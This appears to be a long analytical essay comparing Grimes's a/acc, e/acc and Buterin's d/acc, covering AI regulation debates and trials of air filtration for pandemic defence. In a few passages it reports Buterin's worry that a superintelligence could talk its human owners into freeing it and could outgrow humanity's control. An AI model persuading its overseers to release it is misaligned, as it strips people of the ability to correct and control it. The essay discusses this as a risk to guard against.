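She disagreed most sharply with another participant, whom the notes call Amjad, about open weights. He pointed out that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of dangers that, in his view, never materialised. He thought keeping such models closed had set developers back three years. A programmer had just got Meta's LLaMA model to run on a laptop, and nothing terrible had happened.

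Grimes replied that a few quiet days after a release proved very little, because a year had passed between the leak of her home address and the day someone came to her house to try to kill her. She wanted high barriers around AI with superhuman powers, but still wanted AI used in medicine, science and nuclear safety. She also estimated that 2 to 4 percent of people were sociopaths or psychopaths and claimed that most of them were highly intelligent.

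She gave no source for those claims, but her argument does not depend on them. If ten million people can run a model and one in a million would use it for mass murder, there are ten potential attackers. This reasoning assumes that the model makes a real difference to what those ten can do, which is doubtful for a model that ran on a laptop in 2023 but becomes more plausible as models improve.

Near the end, Grimes asked whether it might be possible to slow AI slightly and speed up human intelligence instead. She suggested brain-computer interfaces, genetic selection and augmentation, and better schools, which she considered much less dangerous than setting a superhuman AI free. These suggestions give some idea of what the "pillars of acceleration" might be, but her proposal departs from the post, in which she wanted to pursue all the pillars. She seems to have been thinking aloud, since she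 also suggested speeding up human intelligence alongside AI.

Slowing AI slightly, as the plan proposes, would not give children from genetically selected embryos or reformed schools time to catch up unless advanced AI were decades away anyway. A child born from a selected embryo in 2024 will turn twenty in 2044, and reformed schools take nearly as long to produce adults. Brain-computer interfaces could help adults sooner, but only if engineers can build ones that greatly improve thinking.

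The founders were more sympathetic to alignment than their slogans suggested. Bayeslord said there was nothing wrong with the work, because people want tools that are predictable and do what they ask. He also favoured interpretability and praised Anthropic's research on it. He objected to people who used the language of safety to seek power and regulation. His examples were requiring a licence to use an advanced chip and hoping that a conflict over Taiwan would destroy its chip factories. He thought such measures would backfire.

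Verdon claimed that e/acc supported alignment more than many doomers did, who in his view had declared the problem impossible and given up. As an engineer, he wanted AI that worked for people, though he thought "alignment" might be the wrong name for this. He refused to tone down the movement's rhetoric. He said that predictions of doom made people depressed, and that the people making them had far more influence over the large AI companies than e/acc did.

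As an example of how to deal with fears about technology, Verdon cited the physicists who had wondered whether an atomic bomb would set the sky on fire and calculated that it would not. But this example supports Grimes, because the physicists did the calculation before they tested the bomb, and they could do it because they understood the relevant reactions. Nobody could do the equivalent for an advanced AI without understanding much more about how it works, which is why Grimes asked for interpretability.

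Verdon also welcomed human augmentation and wanted to accelerate every path, but he thought markets should decide how much to invest in each. Grimes answered that capitalism was not intelligent, and Verdon replied that it was a form of AI. Investors may well pay for augmentation if customers want it. But they have no reason to hold AI back to let human intelligence catch up, so Verdon's approach would not produce the slower path Grimes had suggested.

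Near the end, Bayeslord was still struggling to find a real disagreement, and Grimes told him the tension was only about communication. She was underestimating their differences. The founders shared her support for alignment research, but they opposed licensing powerful hardware, and Verdon saw no reason to delay AI for anything else. Grimes was at least willing to consider restricting access to powerful models and slowing AI down.

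### Her later views on regulation and superintelligence

By November 2023, Grimes was disagreeing with e/acc in public. On November 6, she DJed a San Francisco party called "Keep AI Open". DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes the event as a kind of coming-out party for e/acc, with a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". It took place after OpenAI's first developer conference, but OpenAI did not sponsor it, according to The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party* (2023).

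Grimes told the crowd that she disagreed with "the sentiment of this party" and that people needed to find safer ways of handling AI. Online she wrote that "Regulation is good" and called e/acc "just a meaningless aesthetic", as Exclaim! reported. In March she had lobbied against top-down rules and complained that people mistakenly thought she wanted them. She did not say why she had changed her mind or which regulations she meant.

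In Palladium's *“The Universe Wants Us to Take Her Clothes Off” With Grimes* (2023), published a month later, she said that engineers had never before held so much "hard power", since Britain's great shipbuilders had worked for a king and their designs had taken many people years to put into use. She recalled asking a prominent AI engineer whether he felt pressure about designing the first culture of the universe. He replied that he was only uncovering what was already there, the way physics designs a plane. She disagreed, saying that people shape AI and are responsible for how it turns out. That view is hard to reconcile with e/acc's claim that nobody can stop technological progress.

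Grimes had moved back towards the middle by February 2025. When TIME asked whether she was an accelerationist, she said she was probably a centrist. She opposed a pause and did not want to "regulate people a lot", partly because she feared that regulation might make the United States lose an arms race. However, she thought it was dangerous to use that race to justify building ever stronger AI. She favoured international diplomacy and wanted the main developers to know what the others were doing.

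In the same interview, she criticized accelerationists for having no strategy. She said companies had built social media without any protection for people's mental health, and it was now very hard to take anything away from users who were already hooked. This is a good argument for thinking about safety early. It is also an argument against relying on social pressure alone, which she said she would ideally prefer to regulation, because social pressure did not stop companies from building those products.

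Later that year she endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky, whom she had asked e/acc to stop mocking, and his colleague Nate Soares. She wrote that people were living through their last period as the dominant species and had a "brief window of time" to decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, but her endorsement does not prove that she agreed with this. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, for example, recommended the book even though he doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction.

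Her signature on the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 is much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists her among the artists who signed, and Gizmodo also names her. The statement calls for a conditional prohibition, whereas eight months earlier she had told TIME that she did not think people should pause. She can't consistently support both this prohibition and the acceleration of all AI, though she can still want every other technology to go faster.

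Grimes remained ambivalent. *Elon Musk’s Ex Warns His Invention Is an ‘Imminent Threat’ to Children* (Shetye, 2025), a second-hand tabloid report, quotes her indirectly as saying that in some ways she couldn't wait for superintelligence, but that having children had made this harder. In Interview's *This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus* (2026), she called AI "the most dangerous thing that is ever going to happen" but still hoped people would get to live with superintelligent creatures. She withdrew her earlier claim that capitalism was the best system in the world. She also argued that people who refuse to have anything to do with AI leave the field to less careful companies, and urged them to support Anthropic.

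By then she thought existing AI systems were probably sentient, though she admitted she was biased. She considered it crucial that they trust people not to mistreat them. This idea of safety differs from her 2023 one because it depends on how people treat an AI as well as on how well they understand it. If she is wrong about sentience, an AI that talks about trust may only be imitating the human writing it learned from, and its words would be poor evidence of what it will do.

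Her other appearances in 2026 were mainly about art. *Grimes says AI can make music* (Herrera, 2026) describes a June conference where she discussed songwriting and voice cloning. In October she released the single "Accelerando" from an album that mixes AI with religion and war, according to VICE's *Grimes is Making Music For the End Times* (2026).

### What a/acc leaves unspecified

Grimes never said what should happen if alignment research falls behind. If developers continue anyway, a/acc is e/acc with much more funding for alignment research, which the founders of e/acc did not object to. If developers have to wait, a/acc becomes a conditional pause, and somebody must decide when the research has caught up and stop anyone who goes ahead before then. Her post fits the first version better, since she wanted to do everything simultaneously, but her signature on the 2025 statement fits the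 second.

She did not say who would pay for the research either. AI companies have little reason to fund work that mainly protects bystanders, so a thousandfold increase would probably need money from governments or donors, or a law requiring companies to spend a fixed share of their budgets on alignment. Under such a law, a company that spent more on making AI powerful would also have to spend more on making it safe. But in March 2023 she wanted companies to regulate themselves, and a company that chose to spend this much would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

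She also did not work out who should control the most powerful AI, though her remarks and her support for high barriers to powerful models suggest that she would trust a few good leaders with a great deal of power. She told TIME that her ideal was about twelve "philosopher kings" and named Buterin as a good example, an odd choice because he strongly distrusts concentrated power. In November 2026 she called Musk, her former partner and the head of an AI company, an "unelected king" and urged him to step into the role, according to IBTimes UK's *Grimes Exposes Elon Musk's AI Fantasy Obsession*.

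There is little sign that anyone else adopted the label. Two web searches found only one result that visibly used it, Uproxx's article about the original post. Searches miss deleted posts and private conversations, so a few people may have used it briefly. But when Santiago Cortés surveyed the field in late 2023, she counted at least seven offshoots of e/acc and listed several rival labels without mentioning a/acc. She joked that Grimes was perhaps inventing her own label, apparently unaware that Grimes had done so nine months earlier.

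Grimes made little effort to spread the idea. When a fan complained that the post went over people's heads, she replied that a large audience was counterproductive and wondered whether to delete it. She also chose not to show her music fans the conversation with the e/acc founders, because she thought the argument was not ready for that audience.

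## Buterin's argument for d/acc

Buterin has defended d/acc at length, whereas Grimes left a/acc mostly unexplained. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that technology has been very good for people and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI was an exception and that profit alone would not lead inventors in good directions. He concluded that people should deliberately speed up technologies that protect them without concentrating power. In January 2025, he defined d/acc more precisely and answered his critics in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025).

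Buterin's main evidence that technology has helped is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but improvements in food, sanitation and medicine outweighed them all. The chart is good evidence about most technologies but much weaker evidence about one that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record the result. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds that some progress came from giving up technologies such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and some came from new social arrangements such as voting and civil rights.

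Buterin treats AI as an exception because it could cause irreversible losses. He thinks it may have more in common with the rare cases in which a more intelligent or powerful species replaced a weaker one than with the printing press, which people feared but which turned out well. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation concerned about AI risk, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 percent the year before.

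People might also survive but become the pets of much smarter machines. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He suspects they could eventually talk the child into signing a paper that set them free, and that a superintelligence could similarly persuade its human owners. Nielsen replies that computers are far better than people at chess, yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. Chess is a weak comparison, though, because its audience wants to watch people play, while companies and armies usually want whatever performs best.

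Buterin also fears that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools would let 500 people, or even five, control a country. Dictators have always needed obedient soldiers and attentive informers, but AI could replace both.

Buterin argues that the world already invests too much in some kinds of technology and too little in others, and that maximising profit won't correct this. He therefore disagrees with Andreessen, who would let the market choose which technologies to build. He illustrates the disagreement with three versions of an internet meme about a boy on a road. In the accelerationist version, a bear chases the boy towards a bright castle, so he should run. In the anti-technology version, there is no bear and the castle ahead is dark, so he should stay where he is. In Buterin's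 version, the bear is behind him and the road forks towards both castles, so he has to keep moving and choose the right fork.

### The meanings of the "d"

In 2023, Buterin wrote that the "d" could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. By 2025 he had joined them into one phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He had always thought the meanings were connected, but the later wording, taken literally, requires a technology to meet all the conditions rather than any one of them.

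In d/acc, a technology is "defensive" if it makes protecting people easier relative to harming them. "Differential" comes from Bostrom's idea of choosing which technologies to speed up. A "decentralised" defence works without giving a central authority more power, as when a family buys an air filter instead of relying on a health ministry to impose quarantines. "Democratic" means that power is spread among many people, so that no small elite decides what is true or good for everyone. "Acceleration" means that people should build these technologies quickly, which distinguishes d/acc from a list of technologies to avoid.

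Buterin uses a story set in 2042 to show how the parts of d/acc would work together. A new virus, which could have been five times worse than Covid, reaches a city. A software update lets pocket air testers detect it, most buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Only about 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, but this is enough to end the outbreak within two months without forcing the rest to comply.

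### Does easy defence make people freer?

Buterin argues that easy defence favours democracy because it reduces people's need for a protector. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest, because frightened people accept a protector who then stays in power.

He found another connection while advising Gitcoin Grants, a programme that supports projects on Ethereum through quadratic funding. Donors give small sums, and a shared pool adds more money to projects with many donors. In the simplest version, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If the pool is large enough, a project that gets one dollar from each of a hundred people receives 10,000 dollars, while a project that gets a hundred dollars from one person receives only 100 dollars.

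In one funding round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom some people considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a leader find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work. In his view, this is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. If people can easily protect themselves, the group has fewer of these decisions to make and less need for a board.

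Buterin's main historical example is Switzerland. He credits its mountains with helping it keep an unusually free and decentralised government, even during the Second World War, when Nazi-held territory surrounded it for about four years. Another example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people lived for centuries largely beyond the reach of the lowland states. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also cited Sarah Paine's theory of maritime and continental powers, in which an island such as Britain can safely be open and trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered.

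Castles are an obvious counter-example, because they made defence easy for lords and so helped them dominate the peasants outside as well as hold off rivals. Buterin answers in one sentence that he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". The answer is fair, but with it he concedes that easy defence is not enough to make people free.

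It matters who can afford the defence. Suppose capturing a castle costs ten times as much as building it, and breaking into a farmhouse costs ten times as much as its lock. The offence-defence balance is the same in both cases, but only a lord can pay for a castle, while every farmer can buy a lock.

The effect of a defence also depends on whom it keeps out. The hills of Zomia protected people from states that wanted to rule them, but a defence against foreigners may not protect people from their own rulers. The sea helped protect Japan from invasion, yet the Tokugawa shoguns ruled it through a strict military government. Afghanistan's mountains have hindered several foreign armies without making the country liberal. Even Britain is an awkward example for Buterin, because the sea that protected it also let its navy reach the places it conquered.

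A handful of countries cannot prove or refute a general law, especially when they also differed in wealth, religion and much else. But the examples make it plausible that people tend to be freer when they can cheaply protect themselves from anyone who wants to rule them, including their own government. Buterin needs only this narrower claim, and it does not support defensive technology that only governments can afford.

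### Dropping one part at a time

In 2025, Buterin defended the combination by asking what happens to someone who gives up one part of it and keeps the rest.

Buterin argues that d/acc without defence becomes a decentralised version of e/acc. Some people with this view call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin grants that spreading powerful technology widely may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear most. But if attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as everyone's protector and never giving up power. Wide access also does not help people if AIs collectively become more powerful than humanity.

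Buterin's disagreement with e/acc is therefore about whether technology protects people by default. Supporters of e/acc hope that many equals can hold one another in check, so they would have a reason to prefer d/acc if they became convinced that advanced technology makes attack much easier than defence. If Buterin came to believe that it makes defence much easier, he would have much less reason to be selective about which technologies to accelerate.

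Giving up decentralisation and democracy means seeking safety through central control. Buterin cites a hypothetical in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He objects that the danger often comes from the centre, and gives Covid as an example. Research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a lasting political backlash.

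These cases show that central authorities can fail badly, but not that a decentralised response would have done better. The origin of the virus is also still in dispute. Governments paid for much of the rapid work on vaccines, and Buterin called the vaccine programmes a huge success when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He objects to safety plans that work only if whoever holds coercive power is trustworthy, not to public money. He said many neglected defences against disease would need no coercion and perhaps 5 billion dollars from governments at most.

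Buterin has some evidence that others share his distrust. He asked people on three social media platforms whether they would rather give one organisation a ten-year head start on advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. He tried three kinds of organisation, and most respondents preferred delay in each of the nine cases. Nielsen points out that this is not surprising, because Buterin's followers tend to like alternatives to state-run currency. Buterin's better argument is a thought experiment from the interview, in which a major government, picked at random, will take control of everything. An American who would trust the US government with that power might not trust the Russian or Chinese government with it.

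Giving up acceleration means trying to slow technology down or shrink the economy. Buterin thinks this would forgo enormous benefits and would not last, because whoever cheats without getting caught gets ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it cannot work forever. Nielsen is more hopeful about restraint, because people have often given up dangerous technologies even when large industries profited from them.

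Buterin's argument is stronger against a general slowdown than against a slowdown of AI alone. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, pointed out that most people who want to pause AI are happy for other technology to continue, and he saw this as a narrow dispute about the order in which people build things. Buterin replied that enforcing a pause would probably require something close to a world government, since an AI just below the forbidden level could be worth trillions of dollars. Other factions, he said, would then try to seize that power for their own ends. They might, for instance, ban genetic engineering that raises human intelligence, which he wants to go ahead.

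This reply is about who would enforce a pause and doesn't settle whether the extra time would be useful. Buterin thinks it might be, so he later proposed his soft pause. His point that restraint cannot last forever also doesn't count against a pause that its supporters want to last only two years.

D/acc is also vulnerable to people who don't follow it. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a sympathetic post on LessWrong, doubts that a shared culture can keep people building only the right technologies in the year 2200 if they have incentives to build others. However, d/acc can survive some defections better than a ban can, because an air filter protects the people in a building even if nobody next door follows d/acc.

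### Survive and thrive

Buterin's 2023 essay was mainly about surviving attacks on people's bodies, computers or beliefs. It also described what he hoped people would do once they were safe, including using tools that help large groups make better decisions and eventually merging with AI. He later felt that these hopes had little to do with the rest of the argument. In 2025 he added a third axis, from "survive" to "thrive", to his chart of d/acc technologies because he had noticed that the same inventions often help with both.

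Solar panels and batteries, for example, provide cheap clean energy and keep a house running when the grid fails. Research into why the Covid virus persists in some people's bodies might also help explain Alzheimer's disease. Buterin says that if this link is real, clearing lingering viruses from the body might be key to solving ageing, although this reasoning is very speculative.

The new axis helps with an economic problem. Few people will pay much for protection against a disaster that may never happen, but they will buy solar panels to save money and get the protection as well. But the axis also makes d/acc less selective, because almost any useful invention helps people to thrive. A drug that slows ageing would do so, for example, yet it does not obviously make it easier to defend against anything. If thriving were enough to qualify, d/acc would differ much less from general enthusiasm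 for technology.

### Replies to Buterin

The 2023 essay won approval from people who otherwise disagreed. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns about extinction, had ever shared approvingly. He suggested that a cynic might say this was because Buterin had refused to choose a side. Buterin answered that there are more choices than fast and slow, and that he could probably achieve most by persuading people who already want to build things to build different ones. In 2024, he joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel*, which followed a day of talks on d/acc.

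Some supporters of e/acc saw d/acc as related to their movement. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that Verdon described e/acc as a framework that others can "fork", or copy and take in a new direction, and it counts d/acc as one of the forks. But Buterin disliked e/acc's embrace of military technology and warned against an America-centred view of the world, according to Unlock Blockchain's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of AI Apocalypse*. He said that someone might start building weapons to help Ukraine and find a year later that attention had shifted to the war in Gaza. He therefore doesn't want a defence that is safe only while one favoured country stays both good and dominant.

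Wiblin raised a more practical objection on behalf of e/acc. If society already blocks most new technology, people should push forward wherever they can, and d/acc gives opponents an excuse to say that builders should always be working on something else. Buterin thought this was fair, but said companies could also abuse the label by calling whatever they are building defensive. He had seen this happen at Ethereum, where people responded to recommendations in his blog posts by changing about 10 percent of what they did and redescribing the rest as part of his vision. He said good ideas need "teeth" to prevent this, but added that every ideology has the same problem. d/acc is especially easy to abuse, though, because many technologies can both protect and harm.

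Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a podcast from a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* lists their topics, including whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether AI should slow down, and how open source can spread power. According to a second-hand account from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Buterin compared control of advanced AI by a single company or government to a nuclear monopoly. If that account is right, both men object to concentrated power but disagree about whether competition prevents it. Buterin doubts it does, because an AI that can improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one.

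AI safety researchers have mostly worried that d/acc would take too long. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received and responded by considering the soft pause and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

Nielsen has a different worry, which would remain even if there were plenty of time. Some technologies, which he calls "recipes for ruin", might be easy to make, able to destroy civilisation and impossible to control once people knew how to make them. He thinks the only sensible policy is never to discover them. If they exist, he considers d/acc a good start but not nearly sufficient. Buterin's objection to the freedom tag applies here as well, since an authority that could stop everyone from discovering something would itself be very dangerous. That is a good reason to fear such an authority, but it does not reduce the danger from the technologies. How far d/acc can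 protect people therefore depends partly on whether such technologies exist, which nobody knows.

Nielsen admires much of the essay but also makes a complaint familiar from the political left. He groups d/acc with e/acc and effective altruism as forms of "technocratic capitalism", in which technology is something that a few people do to everyone else. Open source only partly solves this, he argues, because although anyone may rewrite an open-source web browser, hardly anyone has the skill and time, and most people use whatever they are given. He also asks how d/acc relates to wealth inequality.

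Buterin comes closest to answering the complaint in a passage about empowerment in his 2025 essay. He wants people to be free from interference and also to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives, and he cites John Stuart Mill's emphasis on education. He therefore accepts much of Nielsen's standard, but he proposes ways to fund open projects, not a way to redistribute wealth. The complaint is weaker for simple products than for software and AI, because an air filter protects people who have no idea how it works, as long as they can afford one.

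Nielsen also asks who will pay. He writes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) also say in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc has a funding problem. They want people to map the field, check which projects reduce harm and fund the ones that do. Buterin agrees that funding is difficult and admits that decentralisation makes it harder, since companies often earn money by keeping control of what they make.

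His latest proposal, "deep funding", is based on the observation that people are bad at judging large questions. In one study, people offered about 80 dollars to save birds whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the questions the jurors didn't have time for, and the system combines the models in whatever way best fits the jurors' answers. This may be a good way to divide a budget fairly, but it doesn't raise the money for one.

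### When the parts conflict

Buterin's conditions are hard to meet together when the best available defence is centralised. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that this may be common, because a large group can build anything a small group can, and much more. Households use solar panels, for instance, but large factories make them.

Solar panels are a mild case because the manufacturer loses control of a panel once it is on someone's roof. Starlink, a satellite internet service, is a harder case. Buterin praised it in the interview because it keeps people connected when they can't rely on infrastructure on the ground. But Elon Musk's SpaceX runs the network and can cut off users whenever it likes, so people who switch from local infrastructure to Starlink become more dependent on Musk. A useful test for d/acc is therefore whether a defence would keep working if its maker turned against its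 users.

Contagious diseases create another conflict, because each person's safety depends on what others do. In the 2042 story, it was enough for 60 percent of people to cooperate. But in the interview, Buterin imagined an engineered virus that each carrier would pass on to 18 others, and air filters that might cut this to nine. If 60 percent of people cooperated and infected nobody, each carrier would still infect 3.6 others on average, even with the filters, and the epidemic would grow. About 89 percent would have to cooperate to stop it.

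If too few people volunteered, a city would have to choose between compulsion and an epidemic. Its citizens might vote for compulsion, which would be democratic and defensive but not decentralised. Better filters, or vaccines of the kind Buterin also wants, would make this conflict less severe by reducing the number of people who had to cooperate, but the city would still face it until they were ready.

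Openness can conflict with defence as well. Buterin wants biotechnology to be open to public scrutiny, partly because secrecy has damaged trust in it. But if Nielsen's recipes for ruin exist, publishing the research that leads to them would be disastrous, and someone would have to decide what to keep secret.

Buterin's definition seems to settle these cases in favour of decentralisation, because he wants defences that don't give central authorities more power. But he is evidently willing to accept some central control when the danger is great enough and the limits apply to everyone equally. In one version of his soft pause, any one of three international bodies could stop industrial AI hardware from running by withholding its weekly approval.

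## The technologies d/acc would speed up, and how well they work

Buterin (2023) wants defences that work without a trusted authority and sorts the candidates into four fields. The two physical fields are large-scale protection, such as infrastructure that keeps working in a war, and protection against threats too small to see, mainly disease. The two information fields are cyber defence and information defence. Reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is in cyber defence, as when a thief breaks into someone's account. They often can't in information defence, because they may disagree about whether a claim is misinformation or an inconvenient fact.

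Few of these technologies have faced a rigorous test in everyday conditions. Clean indoor air has, and the results so far are disappointing.

### Physical resilience

Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains rather than the blast and radiation. If so, equipment that let towns and households produce their own power and food would save many lives, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

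Solar panels with a battery could keep a house's essential devices running when the grid fails. Suppose the battery stores 10 kilowatt-hours, and the refrigerator, lights, phones and internet router use 2 a day. The battery alone can run them for five days, or indefinitely if the panels produce at least 2 kilowatt-hours even on a dull day. The house also needs a switch that disconnects it from the grid, because many rooftop systems shut down in a blackout to protect repair crews. Electric heating could use 30 kilowatt-hours a day and would empty the same battery in eight hours, so the household would be safer but not very comfortable.

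Household solar power is better protection against storms and attacks on the grid than against nuclear war, the catastrophe Buterin uses to argue for resilience. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could darken the sky for years, which would reduce both harvests and the output of solar panels.

His best example from a real war is Starlink, which he credits with keeping Ukraine online for the first year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. However, a single company controls Starlink. He also counts settling other planets as defence, because a self-sufficient colony might survive a disaster on Earth. He is right that learning to live self-sufficiently would be useful on Earth even if nobody ever settled Mars, but people could learn it much more cheaply here.

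### Clean indoor air

Infected people breathe out tiny particles that can float for hours. Masks and distance help against particles that travel a metre or two, but less against those that build up in a room. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter traps these in a dense mat of fibres as the room's air passes through. Ultraviolet lamps leave the particles in the air but damage the viruses in them.

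Buterin compares cleaning indoor air to the work of nineteenth-century engineers, who ended cholera epidemics by cleaning the water supply. Both can protect people without requiring them to change their behaviour. But a waterworks treats water before anyone drinks it, whereas an infected person releases viruses right beside the people who will breathe them in, so an air cleaner has to remove the viruses faster than others inhale them.

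Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, cite a manufacturer's demonstration that its air filter removed more than 99 percent of virus particles from a room-sized test chamber in 20 minutes. They then tested whether filters prevent illness by randomly assigning English care homes either to receive filters in communal rooms and up to 16 bedrooms or to carry on as usual. Staff recorded residents' symptoms every day for a winter.

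The main data came from 1,158 residents of the 91 homes that completed the trial. Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, and those without averaged 1.04. After adjusting for differences between the homes, Hay and colleagues estimated that filters reduced infections by 8 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 36 percent reduction to a 33 percent increase. The filters may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they probably did not halve infections.

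One possible reason is that the bedroom filters were much weaker than the ones in the chamber. Removing 99 percent of particles in 20 minutes takes the equivalent of about 14 air changes an hour. The bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic metres an hour, or two changes in a bedroom of 30 cubic metres. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined filtration that cuts the average time a particle stays in a room from an hour to a minute. That would take about 60 changes an hour, 30 times what the trial's filters supplied. The trial therefore doesn't refute him. However, its organisers chose gentle settings because residents have to live with the noise and the draught, and his version would need filters that are far more powerful but still quiet enough to leave on.

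Another possible reason is that care home staff wash, dress and feed residents at close range, where a filter across the room can do little. Filters might work better in schools and offices, but *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control*, a pilot study from 2026, reports only three randomised trials in schools, finished or under way.

Two other trials in homes for older people also found no clear benefit. In *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, 135 residents spent some time with a purifier in their room and some without. With the purifier, 25 percent caught an infection, compared with 34 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of this size.

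*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ultraviolet lamps in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian long-term care facilities. The researchers divided each facility into two zones, switched the lamps on in one for six weeks, and swapped the zones after a two-week break. Over about two years, they counted 248 respiratory infections in zones with the lamps off and 227 in zones with them on, a reduction of 9 percent. The confidence interval ran from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

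Shoubridge and colleagues also compared how quickly infections accumulated over the whole study and found 12 percent fewer a week with the lamps on, a statistically significant difference. They added this analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial. It deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned, because researchers who can choose among several analyses afterwards are more likely to find one that shows an effect.

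The results of all three trials slightly favour air cleaning. If air cleaning did nothing, that would still happen about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a small effect. A small effect could still be worth paying for, since residents don't have to do anything, but it would not stop a pandemic.

The lamps in the Australian trial treated air as it flowed past, because ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can injure skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 222 nanometres, penetrates living tissue much less, so a lamp can shine directly into an occupied room and reach viruses soon after someone breathes them out. It is therefore more promising for reducing transmission between people in close contact. It kills viruses effectively in the laboratory, but *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the protocol for a trial in long-term care, describes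 its clinical benefit as unproven.

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tried far-UVC lamps in Danish care facilities with 635 residents. Ten facilities carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in residents' rooms too. The facilities were not assigned at random, and one author is affiliated with the company UV Medico. With only one building in each lamp group, chance differences in outbreaks could hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one. The PRiVII trial has a much better design. It randomly assigns parts of facilities to real lamps or identical-looking dummies that give off only visible light, and it compares infections over three years without residents or researchers knowing which lamps are real.

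### The 2042 pandemic in numbers

Buterin's story of a pandemic in 2042 depends heavily on clean air. In it, filtered air and precautions taken by 60 percent of people together push transmission below one new infection per case, so the outbreak shrinks. He gives no other figures for transmission, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose each case would infect 3 other people without any protection, and filters halve that to 1.5. Suppose also that 60 percent of people are careful and infect 60 percent fewer others. Their care prevents 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of the remaining infections. Each case then infects an average of 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96 others, so the outbreak shrinks.

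The pandemic shrinks very slowly, though. If a newly infected person takes five days to infect others, two months allow 12 rounds of infection. If each round is 0.96 times the size of the last, new cases would still be at 61 percent of their starting level after 12 rounds. In Buterin's story the pandemic has disappeared by then, so his careful citizens must be preventing many more infections than this. If they passed on 90 percent fewer infections, new cases would fall to about 1 percent of their starting level in the same time.

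| Change to the example | Infections per case with filters | With filters and precautions | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.96 | Shrinks slowly |
| Careful people prevent 90 percent of their onward infections | 1.5 | 0.69 | Shrinks quickly |
| Filters prevent a quarter of infections, not half | 2.25 | 1.44 | Grows |
| Each case would infect 5 others without protection | 2.5 | 1.6 | Grows |
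| Each case would infect 18 others without protection | 9 | 5.76 | Grows very quickly |

In the original example, filters have to prevent at least 48 percent of infections for the outbreak to shrink. No trial has shown an effect close to that large. Even if filters did prevent half of infections, these precautions would stop a virus only if each infected person would otherwise infect no more than about 3.1 others. For the virus Buterin imagined in his interview, that number is 18, so the same measures would slow the epidemic but not stop it. They could still save many lives by giving people time to make a vaccine.

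### Early warning and open-source vaccines

A city can gain more time by noticing an outbreak early. If cases double every five days, a response that begins 30 days sooner faces one sixty-fourth as many cases. Buterin guesses that analysts searching social media for reports of unusual illness might have spotted Covid about a month before the world did. Such a signal is much easier to see afterwards than during a flu season.

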